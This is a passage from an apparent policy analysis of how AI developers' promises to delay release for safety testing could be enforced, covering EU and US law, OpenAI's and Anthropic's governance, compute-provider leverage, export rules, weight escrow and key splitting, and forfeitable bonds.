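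The European Union's AI Act gives its regulator earlier notice. Under Article 52, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of California's threshold. The Act's preamble points out that developers can know this before training ends because they allocate computing power well in advance. The notice contains no promise about how the developer will test or release the model, and the developer doesn't have to wait for approval.

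Developers make these promises by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but developers that follow the Code can more easily show that they comply with the EU AI Act. A signatory must write a safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and it undertakes to proceed with a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable under criteria it sets itself. In a letter about state regulation, OpenAI (2025) said it was the first American AI company to announce that it would sign.

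Article 93 of the Act can bind a developer more firmly. If the Commission has serious concerns about a model, it can open a dialogue with the developer and make safety measures that the developer offers legally binding. The developer could not then withdraw its offer on its own. But this power is designed for risks the Commission has already identified, so it would be hard to use for a promise about an untrained model.

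| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | In force | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | In force, with fines for these models possible since August 2026 |
| Who enforces it | Attorney general | Attorney general and the Department of Financial Services | European Commission |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
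| What would bring the maximum to $1.5 billion | 1,500 violations | 501 violations | Annual revenue of $50 billion |

Only the European fine rises with a company's revenue, so it is the most serious threat to a rich developer. Even so, a developer with $10 billion in revenue would risk $300 million to gain $1.5 billion. The Act's duties also apply mostly to models on the European market, so a developer that used its model only for internal research might argue that they did not cover it.

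Legislators can also change these laws. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would create a duty of care for AI companies and override state AI laws. As of mid-November, Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI bill. California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, so a provider that relies on SB 53 is also relying on Congress not to override it.

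### Who could sue under a contract?

A published safety framework is usually not a contract, because nobody has given the developer anything in return for it. American courts will sometimes enforce a promise without a bargain if the promisor should have expected somebody to rely on it, somebody did, and injustice would otherwise result. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* (1981), an influential summary of American contract law by the American Law Institute, sets out this rule, known as promissory estoppel. The rule would be a weak basis for a $2 billion decision, because a developer that openly reserved the right to change its policy can reply that nobody should have relied on the old version.

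A signed agreement is much stronger because each party can sue to enforce it. So can an outsider whom the parties intended to benefit, such as an evaluator they name in the agreement. Members of the public generally can't sue merely because keeping the promise would have made them safer.

The usual remedy is damages, which aim to put the injured party where it would have been if the other side had kept its promise. If the developer releases the model on day 20, the chip provider has still received its rent and may even earn more by serving the model's new users. Its financial loss, and therefore its damages, could be close to nothing.

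The parties could try to solve this by fixing the damages in advance. But under the Restatement, an unreasonably large sum is an unenforceable penalty, and what counts as reasonable depends on the injured party's loss. To deter the developer, the sum has to exceed the developer's gain of $1.5 billion. A provider that has lost little would struggle to defend such a large sum.

A court order suits the promise better than damages, because a judge can forbid a release before it happens. Courts usually refuse an order when money would be enough, so the difficulty of putting a price on the harm is a reason to grant one. The provider would still need to learn of the plan in time and persuade a judge within days. An order does little once the developer has published the weights, and nobody will ask for one against research use they don't know about.

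*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes a related promise, in which AI companies commit in advance to give away a large share of any profits so great that only a transformative breakthrough in AI could produce them. A company might agree because such profits are unlikely and far off when it signs, while it gains goodwill immediately. The proposal therefore relies on the company's incentives changing after it signs, the same change that makes promises about testing fragile.

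Shareholders might object that directors have no right to give away future profits. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues concluded that Delaware law would probably allow it, since courts there give directors wide latitude over business decisions and corporate giving. Directors who agree to a costly delay before releasing a model could make a similar case. A company could also try to evade a promise to share profits by moving them to another firm that never signed. A developer might likewise transfer a model's weights to an affiliate, so a contract about the model would have to cover whoever holds the weights as well as the company that trained it.

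A promise about testing is harder to enforce than a windfall clause, which requires a payment that a court can order a rich company to make. The testing promise covers the developer's conduct during a few particular months, and a court that rules two years later can't change what the developer did then.

### OpenAI's agreements with two attorneys general

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit whose mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. It later proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of its business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California pressed for changes. In October 2025, they accepted a plan that kept the nonprofit in control of a new public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose.

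The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the conditions. California's version is a signed memorandum, which the California Department of Justice (2025) published. Several of its terms bear directly on promises about future models:

- On safety and security, the corporation's directors may consider only the mission, and must disregard the financial interests of stockholders.
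- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the model passes the company's own risk thresholds.
- The committee's chair sits on the nonprofit's board and not the corporation's, but can attend the corporation's board meetings and receives its safety information.
- The nonprofit alone appoints the corporation's directors, and it can remove them.
- The San Francisco Superior Court hears disputes, and the memorandum ends only if both sides agree in writing.

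The first term departs from the usual rule for a Delaware public benefit corporation, whose directors normally have to balance stockholders' financial interests against the public benefit and the interests of other people the company affects. At OpenAI, directors are not supposed to consider the $1.5 billion at all when they decide whether a model is safe to release. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that campaigned over the restructuring, called this requirement "critical".

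The last term meets the condition that a developer must not be able to cancel its promise alone, and no safety framework meets that condition. But OpenAI can still change much of what the memorandum protects. It only has to give the attorney general advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority, and 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agrees to a change of control or a change to the corporation's mission. The nonprofit keeps control only while it holds a special class of shares, which its board may decide to give up. To stop any of these changes, the attorney general would have to find grounds in general charity law.

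The committee also has the power to stop a release, but no duty to use it in any particular case. Suppose OpenAI were the developer in the invented example. On day 20, managers might tell the committee that a careless rival was about to release a similar model, and that humanity would be better off if OpenAI released first. The committee could accept this argument without considering money. Competition can therefore be a reason to break a promise even without a profit motive, because people who care only about the mission may believe that beating rivals serves it.

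The decision-makers may not be very independent either. The memorandum required only one nonprofit director besides the committee's chair to stay off the corporation's board, and gave OpenAI a year to arrange it. In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), a critic named Weissman called the nonprofit's control "illusory", saying no one had ever seen it impose its values on the business. The new committee may be more active, but a provider would want to see it stop a profitable release before relying on it.

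Outsiders have no rights under these terms. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in this case are "all of humanity". A compute provider could complain to the attorney general of Delaware or California, but it could not enforce the memorandum.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the company's directors. The trustees own no shares in Anthropic, take no part of its profits and are independent of its managers and investors. Anthropic filed to go public on October 26, 2026, and Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) describes the voting arrangements in the filing. Apart from the election of those directors, the seven co-founders control 50.1% of the vote on almost everything through a single share held by a jointly owned company. They keep that control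 until the jointly owned company has had fewer than three of them in it for 90 days.

Ordinary shareholders will therefore have very little power to make Anthropic break a promise. But the founders will still have a great deal of freedom, and they may feel competitive pressure just as strongly.

The trust's main power is also slow. If Anthropic were the developer in the example and released its model on day 20, the trustees could replace the directors who allowed it, but the model would already be out. Fear of losing their seats might restrain directors beforehand if they expected the trustees to object. But the trustees don't have to treat an early release as a breach, particularly if the board had first amended the policy, which it can do without their approval after consulting them. The trust's power has no end date, but it too can be amended.

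A provider that owned stock would have slightly more influence. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors have a duty to balance profit against the public benefit. Under Delaware law, investors in a listed public benefit corporation can sue over that duty if together they hold at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. The court would judge how the directors weighed those interests, and it could find a release on day 20 acceptable.

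## Can a compute provider make access depend on a promise?

A compute provider can demand a promise as a condition of access, because it must decide before the model exists whether to supply the chips. It can also switch the machines off during training without a judge's permission, although the developer could sue if the contract didn't allow it. Courts and attorneys general usually act only after a developer has broken its promise.

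The difficulty is timing, because the developer in the invented example can hardly break its testing promise until training has produced a usable model, and by then it has the weights.

The provider keeps some power after training if the developer also needs its chips to run the finished model. Testing, internal research and paid services all use chips, and a popular model needs many. In May 2026 Amodei said Anthropic had "difficulties with compute" because it had planned for tenfold annual growth but its revenue and usage had grown at an annual rate of 80-fold, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). A developer that short of chips might accept conditions it would otherwise refuse. A long contract to serve the developer's customers therefore gives a provider more influence over a release than a contract for a single training run.

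### Four roles for the provider

In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues proposed that compute providers act as intermediaries between AI developers and regulators, much as airlines check passengers' identities and refuse boarding to some of them. They described four roles for providers, and governments have acted on only parts of them.

| Role | The 2024 proposal | By early December 2026 |
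|---|---|---|
| Securing | Protect weights and data better than ordinary customers need | A US export rule asks some buyers of American chips in China to show their security measures |
| Record keeping | Keep records on customers who use very large amounts of computing power | A proposed US rule on foreign customers has apparently not become final |
| Verifying | Check who the customer is, what type of work it runs and how much computing it uses | US export rules require identity checks in some cases |
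| Enforcing | Refuse, slow or stop service to customers who break the rules | The US restricts large-scale service to companies based in China and some other countries |

One of their suggestions comes close to the invented example. Before supplying chips for a run above a legal threshold, a provider could require proof that the developer had notified the government. The provider would act before training, on something it can check. But the proof would cover only the notice, not what the developer does with the model months later.

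Heim and colleagues also suggested that providers write safety conditions into their own terms of service and enforce them without waiting for a government. A provider could impose a milder penalty than a complete cut-off, such as fining the customer or reducing its computing power. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have given operators of large clusters some duties of this kind.

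### What the provider can see

Providers already collect information to bill customers accurately and keep their machines running. A provider usually knows who the customer is, which chips they rented and for how long. It can measure how much power the cluster draws, how much data moves between machines, and often how hard each chip is working. It normally can't see the customer's code or training data, and without them, according to Heim and colleagues, it can't confirm that the customer ran a particular evaluation or how the model scored.

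The provider can estimate the size of a run from its billing records. If N is the number of chips, P the peak speed of each in operations per second, t the time in seconds and u the share of peak speed that the chips actually reach, the total is about

u × N × P × t.

Suppose a customer rents 50,000 chips for 90 days, and each chip runs at 40% of its peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second. Together, the chips perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations, which is above California's threshold. The total is an upper limit for any single run, because the customer may have divided the chips among several smaller jobs.

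To tell these cases apart, the provider can look for patterns. A large training run keeps tens of thousands of chips busy at a fairly steady rate and sends little data outside the data centre. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers, trained on records of more than 3,000 jobs, that distinguished ten designs of AI model with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues warn that these jobs were more uniform than those in a commercial data centre, and that even a 5% error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. A customer could also disguise its work, though this would probably slow the work down.

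These methods are much less useful for the invented promise. An evaluator testing the model, a researcher using it to write code for its successor and a customer asking it a question are all running the finished model, so their work looks similar from outside. Heavy internet traffic might reveal paying customers, but on day 30 the provider would struggle to tell whether the chips were running permitted tests or forbidden research.

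### What should a developer disclose before training?

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies agreed to assess the risks of their models "before and during training", where appropriate, and to be open about how they did so. They could withhold details from the public if publishing them would increase risk or cause commercial harm out of proportion to the benefit to society, but they would still share those details with trusted actors, such as their home governments. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) sets out what this could mean in practice.

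| What the developer could disclose | How it would help | Why the public might not get all of it |
|---|---|---|
| Start and end dates | Evaluators and governments can prepare | Rivals could change their own release plans |
| Expected FLOP | Governments learn whether the run crosses a legal threshold | It hints at costs and performance |
| Training data | Others can judge some risks, such as biological ones | Good data is a commercial advantage |
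| Expected capabilities and risks | Governments can prepare for them | It hints at performance |
| Plans for monitoring the run | Others can see whether the developer would notice surprises | They might expose weaknesses |
| The cluster's location, owner and size | Governments can rule out secret runs | It hints at costs and might help attackers |
| Security measures | Governments can see where a company needs help | Details would help attackers |
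| Who will test the model, with what resources and for how long | Others can later compare the plan with what happened | Little reason |

Belfield argues that disclosure would be a small burden on companies, because they already have all this information. The figures can also be checked against one another. For example, a forecast of modest capabilities would look odd if the training run were enormous.

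The plan for testing matters most here. If a developer says before training that an outside evaluator will have 90 days, everyone can see later whether the evaluator got them. Belfield sees little commercial reason for secrecy, since companies publish details of their testing afterwards anyway. Early notice could also speed up the tests by letting evaluators reserve staff, which would make the promise easier to keep. However, publishing a plan does not oblige the developer to follow it.

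A provider could use its own records to confirm some of these disclosures, including the dates, the size of the cluster and roughly how much computing the run used. It could not confirm how long the evaluator had. Belfield's example of a trusted actor is a home government rather than a compute provider. That seems wise when the provider builds its own models, because a rival would have a strong interest in a competitor's release dates and expected performance.

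### Know-your-customer rules

A provider also has to know who is making the promise. Know-your-customer rules have long required banks to check their customers' identities, and the US government has tried to extend such rules to cloud companies.

A 2021 executive order required the Commerce Department to propose identity checks on foreign customers of American cloud providers. The U.S. Department of Commerce (2024) published its proposal after President Biden's 2023 order on AI had also called for reports on foreign customers that train very large models. The department's export-control bureau, BIS, noted that other industries already had similar requirements. No final rule seems to have followed. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* lists it as proposed but not enacted, and President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The proposal concerned only foreign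 customers, so even if finalized it would not have covered a provider renting chips to Anthropic or OpenAI. Heim and colleagues had suggested including American developers of the most advanced models.

Identity checks have advanced further in export controls. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have made them part of a worldwide licensing system, but the Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule. It has still imposed many of the same conditions in individual deals, according to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026). A US rule that took effect on January 15 (Federal Register, 2026) allows case-by-case approval of exports to China of some advanced chips, such as Nvidia's H200, if the buyer has "rigorous" checks to keep out unauthorised remote users. The exporter must also list any remote users from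 China, Russia and six other places.

BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power is not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 narrows this exemption. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round limits on shipping chips. Suppliers now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other places under a US arms embargo.

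The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance". January's rule covers chips rated below 21,000 units each, so reaching the threshold would take more than 570 of them, far fewer than a frontier training run needs. Data centres that already provide this much processing performance have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

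The US government can therefore put conditions on access to large amounts of computing power, although the condition here is where the customer has its headquarters rather than how it will test its model. The threat to restrict future supplies could also help enforce promises about models, since a developer that has finished one model will soon want chips for the next.

Congress may also make it easier for providers to report customers. The Cloud Security Act, which two members of the House introduced in June, would let cloud companies tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse of their services (IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026)). But its sponsors are concerned with foreign adversaries, and an American developer that cut its testing short probably wouldn't be a suspect.

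### SpaceX's lease to Anthropic

In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic the whole of Colossus 1, a data centre with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. In posts quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's blog, Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, then said he had spent a lot of time with senior Anthropic staff to learn how they make sure that its model Claude is good for humanity. He also said SpaceX could take the chips back if Anthropic's AI did things that "harm humanity". *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the press release did not mention this right and that it is unclear whether the contract does.

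Musk's condition would be hard to use for enforcing a promise about testing. It doesn't specify a test, a judge or a training run. It also applies only after an AI has acted harmfully, whereas a waiting period is meant to catch problems before release. Other compute contracts may have stricter terms, but companies rarely publish these contracts in full.

The terms SpaceX disclosed to investors are commercial. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, and either side can end the agreement with 90 days' notice (The Standard's *Musk says SpaceX agreed only six month Colossus AI lease to Anthropic*). Musk later described the deal as a 180-day lease, after which either side can cancel on 90 days' notice, and said SpaceX might need the chips back "if compute gets super tight" (The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*).

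A provider could use a general right to cancel as a safety sanction, but the notice period would make it slow. If the developer in the example released its model on day 20 and the provider gave 90 days' notice at once, service would continue until day 110, long after the testing period should have ended. The provider would need a separate right to suspend service immediately.

### Ways round the provider

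Some developers don't need an outside provider. Google builds data centres for its own AI products, and SpaceX's AI lab, xAI, uses the supercomputer Colossus 2. Heim and colleagues want the rules for compute providers to cover such in-house supply, so that a company can't escape them by saying it has no customer. That might help a regulator, but a company's own data centre division is not an independent party that can hold it to a promise.

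A developer that rents chips could stay below a provider's reporting threshold by splitting a training run, for example by training for a month with each of three providers and moving the partly trained weights between them. Heim and colleagues compare this to breaking up a bank transfer to avoid a report. They suggest that providers measure the rate of computing as well as the total, since a cluster big enough for a frontier run is noticeable even if the customer uses it only briefly. Providers could also share information about suspicious customers in ways that protect privacy. Neither measure would stop a developer from training openly with the provider that demanded the promise and then doing the forbidden research somewhere else, perhaps in a country with looser rules.

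Ending service does not take back weights that the developer has already copied. It is also hard to limit the penalty to one model. Heim and colleagues judged that providers could easily cut off a whole account but could not block a particular model without seeing the customer's code or data. To punish an early release, a provider might have to shut down the developer's older products too, including some that other businesses depend on, and it might be unwilling to do that.

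### The provider's own interests

A provider has little financial reason to enforce a promise that mainly protects the public. At SpaceX's price, suspending a customer for 90 days would cost the provider about $3.75 billion in rent unless another customer rented the chips. That is two and a half times what the developer in the example gains from its breach.

A provider that has invested in the developer may profit from the breach. If it owned 10% of the developer, its share of the extra $1.5 billion would be about $150 million. Heim and colleagues warned in 2024 that close partnerships, such as Microsoft's with OpenAI and Amazon's with Anthropic, create "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting", because both companies gain from rapid progress.

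A provider that competes with the developer has the opposite temptation, to use a vague safety condition as an excuse to harm a rival, much as Williamson's captor might invent a reason to keep a valuable hostage. Musk had called Anthropic "evil" three months before leasing it Colossus 1. The investor Gene Munster told Roytburg that there was an 80% chance the deal would still exist in two years, and that the provision mattered less than "who's running the provision". A developer with such a provider would be wise to insist on narrow conditions and long notice, but these would also make it harder for the provider to act on a real breach.

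For providers with close ties to developers, Heim and colleagues recommended outside scrutiny, protection for whistleblowers and perhaps limits on those partnerships. They also raised the possibility that governments could license compute providers, as they license operators of other critical infrastructure. A provider that could lose its licence for supplying chips improperly would have its own reason to check on its customers. But the licence would give it no added reason to enforce a promise that went beyond the regulator's conditions.

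## What would escrow secure?

Escrow could give a relying party some leverage over a developer that already has its model's weights. A third party, the escrow agent, holds something valuable and releases it only when agreed conditions are met. If the agent held something the developer needed to use its finished model, the developer would find it much harder to back out of its promises after training.

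### How software escrow works

Software companies usually give customers only object code, the version of a program that a computer can run. They keep the source code, which programmers need to repair or change the program. A customer that depends on the program could be left unable to repair it if the supplier goes bankrupt, but the supplier doesn't want to reveal its trade secrets to every customer. As a compromise, the supplier can deposit the source code with an escrow agent.

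The law firm Pinsent Masons describes the standard terms of NCC, a British escrow agent. The supplier has 30 days to deposit the code. NCC then tests it as thoroughly as the parties have agreed. In the simplest test, NCC lists the files and checks that they open and contain no viruses. In the most thorough, it compiles the code and confirms that this reproduces the working program. NCC hands the code to the customer if the supplier becomes insolvent or seriously neglects its duty to maintain the software.

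According to SCL's guide for customers, *Investing in business continuity* (2003), an escrow contract may define the deposit too narrowly, and the supplier may let the deposit go out of date or leave out other companies' software that the program needs. Customers often sign the supplier's standard form, which may require no checks and let the supplier challenge any release. In *Source Code Escrow* (2001), Mezrich doubts that customers need escrow, partly because agents seldom release anything. Mezrich also criticises agents' terms on confidentiality and liability.

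Regulators use escrow too. A California regulation, *Placement in Escrow Required*, bars a voting system from the state's elections unless its source code is in an approved escrow facility. The California Elections Code lets the state open the deposit to verify that the software on a machine is identical to the version it approved. Vendors have a strong reason to comply because their machines can't be used in the state's elections until they deposit the code.

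North Carolina had more trouble with a 2005 law that required voting-machine vendors to deposit all their code, including code from other companies. Diebold, a large vendor, sued to avoid the requirement, and the digital-rights group EFF helped persuade the judge to dismiss the case. The state elections board certified Diebold anyway that same week (Carlson, 2005, *North Carolina Certifies Voting Machine Vendors*), but the law was strict enough that Diebold later withdrew from the state's procurement process.

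### What a developer could deposit

A software customer wants access to something it lacks, whereas the provider in the invented example wants to stop a developer from using a model the developer already has. Most deposits would not prevent the developer from using it.

| Deposit | What the relying party gains | What the developer can still do on day 20 |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the weights | Evidence of which model existed, and perhaps a copy to test | Release its own copy or use it for research |
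| The training plan and records | Something to compare with the developer's later conduct | The same |
| Evaluation results | A bad result that the developer can't quietly rewrite | The same, or release a version that nobody tested |
| The only key to the weights | A say in whether the model runs | Only what the agent or the hardware permits |

A copy of the weights in escrow would help an evaluator if the developer later refused to cooperate. The escrow agent could confirm that the copy runs, but before release the agent would have no product to compare it with, so the developer could deposit an earlier, weaker version undetected.

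Evaluators may not need a deposit to run their tests. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial in which the UK AI Safety Institute tested an Anthropic model on secret biology questions. The trial put the model and the questions in a secure enclave, an isolated part of a computer, so that neither side could see the other's material. Each side could refuse any computation, and the evaluation took under two hours. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) reports a similar evaluation of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, though the largest models will need secure clusters of many machines. Neither arrangement limited what the developer did with its own copy of the model.

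Pinsent Masons also mentions lenders who take source code as security and get access to it if the borrower defaults. A developer would hate to lose its weights this way, so the threat might deter a breach. But if the developer broke its promise by releasing a model too early, carrying out the threat would give another company the untested model, so money is a safer thing to forfeit.

The training plan is the only one of the four that can exist in full before training begins. A deposited copy would show whether the developer later rewrote it, and a hash commitment could show the same thing without an escrow agent. Records of the training run are harder to check. The best test of source code is to rebuild the program from it, but the equivalent test here, retraining the model from its records, would cost another $2 billion.

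Evaluation results are only useful if they describe the model that people use. *Silent Updates* (2026) examined nine AI providers and found none that let an outsider fully connect the model on sale to the version in the safety report. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) suggests a way to connect the two, as part of a plan to control training data. A trust would send the compute provider a digital fingerprint of the approved weights, and the provider would refuse to run any others. This would fail if the developer ran the model on its own hardware.

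A model's weights and test results don't exist before training, so at that stage the developer can only promise to deposit them in escrow, and it could break that promise too.

### Custody that the developer can't bypass

A deposit restrains release only if the developer cannot run the model without someone else's agreement. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) calls this shared model governance. One method is model splitting, in which each party holds a different part of the weights. Its strength depends on how hard it would be for one party to reconstruct the rest, and a developer that still had its data and training code would be well placed to try. Other methods use cryptography to let several parties run a model together without revealing their shares, or rely on secure hardware. The paper notes that relatively little work has been done on model splitting for this purpose.

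*Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) proposes a way for several compute providers to run a model together without any of them being able to assemble a usable copy. In simplified form, suppose one provider's part of the model produces a list of numbers h, which the next provider multiplies by its weights W. The scheme scrambles h with an invertible matrix T and gives the second provider WT⁻¹ instead of W. The scrambling cancels out:

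(WT⁻¹)(Th) = Wh.

Pieces scrambled in different ways don't fit together, which hinders an attacker who collects them one at a time. So far the evidence comes from simulations on a single machine. According to the paper, the method also stops people from inspecting or disabling the weights, which prevents safety evaluations. That is a serious drawback if custody is meant to allow time for tests.

Model locking is closer to what the provider needs. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a scheme in which chips encrypt the weights during training, and the model then runs only in authorised environments unless an oversight body grants a key. The developer would never have a usable copy to publish. But its researchers could still train and test the model on authorised chips, and it is unclear what would stop them from also using it to write code for its successor. Locking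 would therefore support the promise about release much better than the promise about internal research. The paper recommends pairing locking with measures that restrain risky development before the weights exist, such as limits on FLOP.

Physical custody is another possibility. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests keeping a model's weights in a few data centres, with security that another party can verify. That security has to work against insiders, because the developer's own staff are best able to make an extra copy. According to the paper, security against the most capable states could take many years to achieve.

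In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) describe a secure weight module, a proposed device that would hold the weights and do all the computing inside a tamper-resistant case. They think it could support "verifiable commitments about model deployment and access", but that a complete module is probably several years from production. Even with a complete module, someone could train an imitation on the model's answers. They also say that designers must decide early who will hold the keys. In today's secure hardware, the vendor holds them by default, so a chip maker could become the escrow agent without anyone having chosen it.

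None of these proposals works out a scheme for escrow agreed before a training run. The public literature does not seem to contain one that specifies who the escrow agent would be, when custody would begin and what result would release the key.

### The Clipper chip

The US government tried to introduce key escrow on a large scale in the 1990s. Its Clipper chip encrypted phone calls, but the government kept a way to decrypt them for wiretaps. According to the Department of Justice's *Attorney General Makes Key Escrow Encryption Announcements* (1994), each chip had its own 80-bit key, which the government split between the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and a division of the Treasury. Either part was useless alone, so an agency with legal authority for a wiretap had to apply to both.

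A simple way to split a key K like this is to give one agent a random string R of the same length and the other K ⊕ R, which has a 1 wherever K and R differ. Combining the two strings in the same way recovers K. Each string looks random by itself, so a thief with only one still has 2⁸⁰ (about 1.2 × 10²⁴) possible keys to search.

The splitting was sound, but another part of the system was flawed. The chip attached to each message a field that helped wiretappers find the key, and a 16-bit checksum was supposed to prevent users from tampering with that field. In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed that a user could try forged fields until one passed, because the checksum had only 65,536 possible values. The user could then use the chip's strong encryption without the escrow. An AI developer could similarly evade escrow by secretly keeping an unlocked copy of its weights.

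NIST (1994) described the standard as voluntary. Few people bought the phones, and the project had been abandoned by 1996. Buyers gained nothing from giving the government access to their calls, but a developer might accept escrow in return for AI chips.

Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (1998) argued in *The Risks Of "Key Recovery," "Key Escrow," And "Trusted Third-Party" Encryption* that any such system creates a new way to get at the secrets it protects. A store of keys attracts thieves, and insiders may abuse it out of greed, ideology or fear of blackmail. Splitting each key reduces these risks but at least doubles the escrow agents' costs.

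Much of this criticism concerned the government's demand for secret access to nearly all encrypted data, within two hours, at any time of day. Escrow for AI models would involve few deposits, owners who knew about every release, and weeks to decide. Abelson and colleagues accept that small key-recovery systems are not difficult to build. However, a single frontier model could be valuable enough to attract the most capable attackers.

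### How an agent could fail

Suppose the technology worked, and the developer in the invented example could use its model outside the tests only with a key split between two agents. The developer would need help from both agents to break its promise on day 20. The provider could then supply the chips without trusting the developer's later motives, but it would have to trust the agents.

Theft would be less of a danger than if the agents stored readable weights, because a thief would need both halves of the key and the encrypted file. Anyone who stole a readable copy would have the whole model, and Gekker and colleagues note that relatively little extra training can remove its safeguards. Few agents could pay compensation for a stolen frontier model.

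The deposit could also be false or incomplete. The agents could check that their key unlocked the weights the evaluator was testing, but they would struggle to prove that the developer had no other copy. Software escrow agents don't face this problem, because the supplier is free to keep its own source code.

A dispute about whether the developer had met the "stated standard" would be expensive for the developer, because its model would stay locked. In software escrow, it is normally the customer who suffers while the agent holds the code during a dispute. If the $1.5 billion gain from breaking the promise were spread evenly over 90 days, each extra day would cost the developer about $17 million. The agents could avoid judging the tests by acting only on the evaluator's signed report, but then the evaluator would effectively control the release.

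The developer might also persuade the agents to cooperate, particularly if it paid their fees. If each agent had a 5% chance of giving in, the chance that two independent agents would both give in is 0.25%. But if each had a 2% chance of losing its half of the key, the chance that nobody could unlock the model would rise from 2% with one agent to about 4% with two. The agents also may not be independent if both hope for future business from the same developer.

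A government could order an agent under its jurisdiction to hand over its half. Both of Clipper's agents belonged to the same government, so the split offered little protection against that government. Abelson and colleagues warned that national agencies might use such powers to favour their own country's companies. One government would find it harder to compel agents in two countries, though either country's government could then block the model's release.

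An agent would still have its half of the key if it went bankrupt or if a competitor of the developer bought it. The developer's own bankruptcy raises different problems, which Raymond discusses in *Software Licenses, Source Code Escrows, and Trustee Powers*. American bankruptcy law can void a term that releases a deposit because the supplier has filed for bankruptcy. Raymond also quotes lawyers who warned in 1986 that an agent might have to return the deposit to the bankrupt company's estate. Congress gave licensees of intellectual property more protection in 1988, but a compute provider with no licence to the model might not benefit. If the developer went bankrupt on day 20, the trustee in charge of its assets would have a duty to raise money for creditors, and might go to court to get the key before the remaining 70 days of testing were over.

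## Could a forfeitable bond deter a breach?

Money is easier to hold in escrow than a model, because the developer can't keep a copy of the money. A developer could therefore hand over a large sum before the training run and agree to forfeit the money if it broke its promise.

Such an arrangement is a bond, a cash version of Williamson's hostages. The developer makes the promise, and a beneficiary, such as a compute provider or regulator, can claim the money if the developer breaks it. Many bonds also have a guarantor, usually a bank or insurance company, that promises to pay if the developer doesn't.

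| Form | Who pays the beneficiary | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cash or government securities | A custodian, from money the developer has already handed over | It ties up a lot of money |
| Letter of credit | A bank, once the beneficiary presents the agreed documents | The bank checks the documents and not the facts |
| Surety bond | A surety company, once the developer defaults | The company may dispute the claim or go bankrupt |
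| Self-bond | The developer | It may have nothing left |

American coal-mining law allows all four, according to GAO's *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018), a report by the US Congress's auditors.

To fine a developer, a state has to win a case and then collect, and a statute limits the amount. With a bond, the parties choose the amount in advance, and the developer gives up control of the money before it has any reason to break its promise. Liability insurance pays for harm, so if the developer released its model on day 20 and nobody got hurt, an insurer would owe nothing, but the developer could still lose its bond. An insurer also bears the loss itself, while a surety company that pays can normally demand the money back from the developer. A model by Kuwana suggests that surety bonds can sometimes control environmental risks better than liability insurance.

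### How large must the bond be?

Let G be the developer's gain from a breach, B the size of the bond, and p the probability that the beneficiary proves the breach and collects. A developer that breaks its promise gains G and expects to lose pB. If it cares only about money, it will keep its promise when

pB > G, or B > G/p.

In the invented example, G is $1.5 billion. If p is 0.6, the bond must exceed $2.5 billion. A developer that could otherwise earn 8% on that money gives up $200 million by locking it away for a year, so the finished model has to be worth more than $2.2 billion, rather than $2 billion, for the run to go ahead. That cost would fall by about half if the custodian held securities paying 4% and the developer kept the interest.

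A developer may also lose customers when somebody proves a breach. If that costs it R, the condition becomes p(B + R) > G, so B must exceed G/p − R. The last column of the table assumes R is $500 million.

| Chance of proof (p) | Bond must exceed | Cost of locking that up for a year at 8% | Bond must exceed, with lost reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | $1.67 billion | $133 million | $1.17 billion |
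| 0.6 | $2.5 billion | $200 million | $2 billion |
| 0.3 | $5 billion | $400 million | $4.5 billion |
| 0.1 | $15 billion | $1.2 billion | $14.5 billion |

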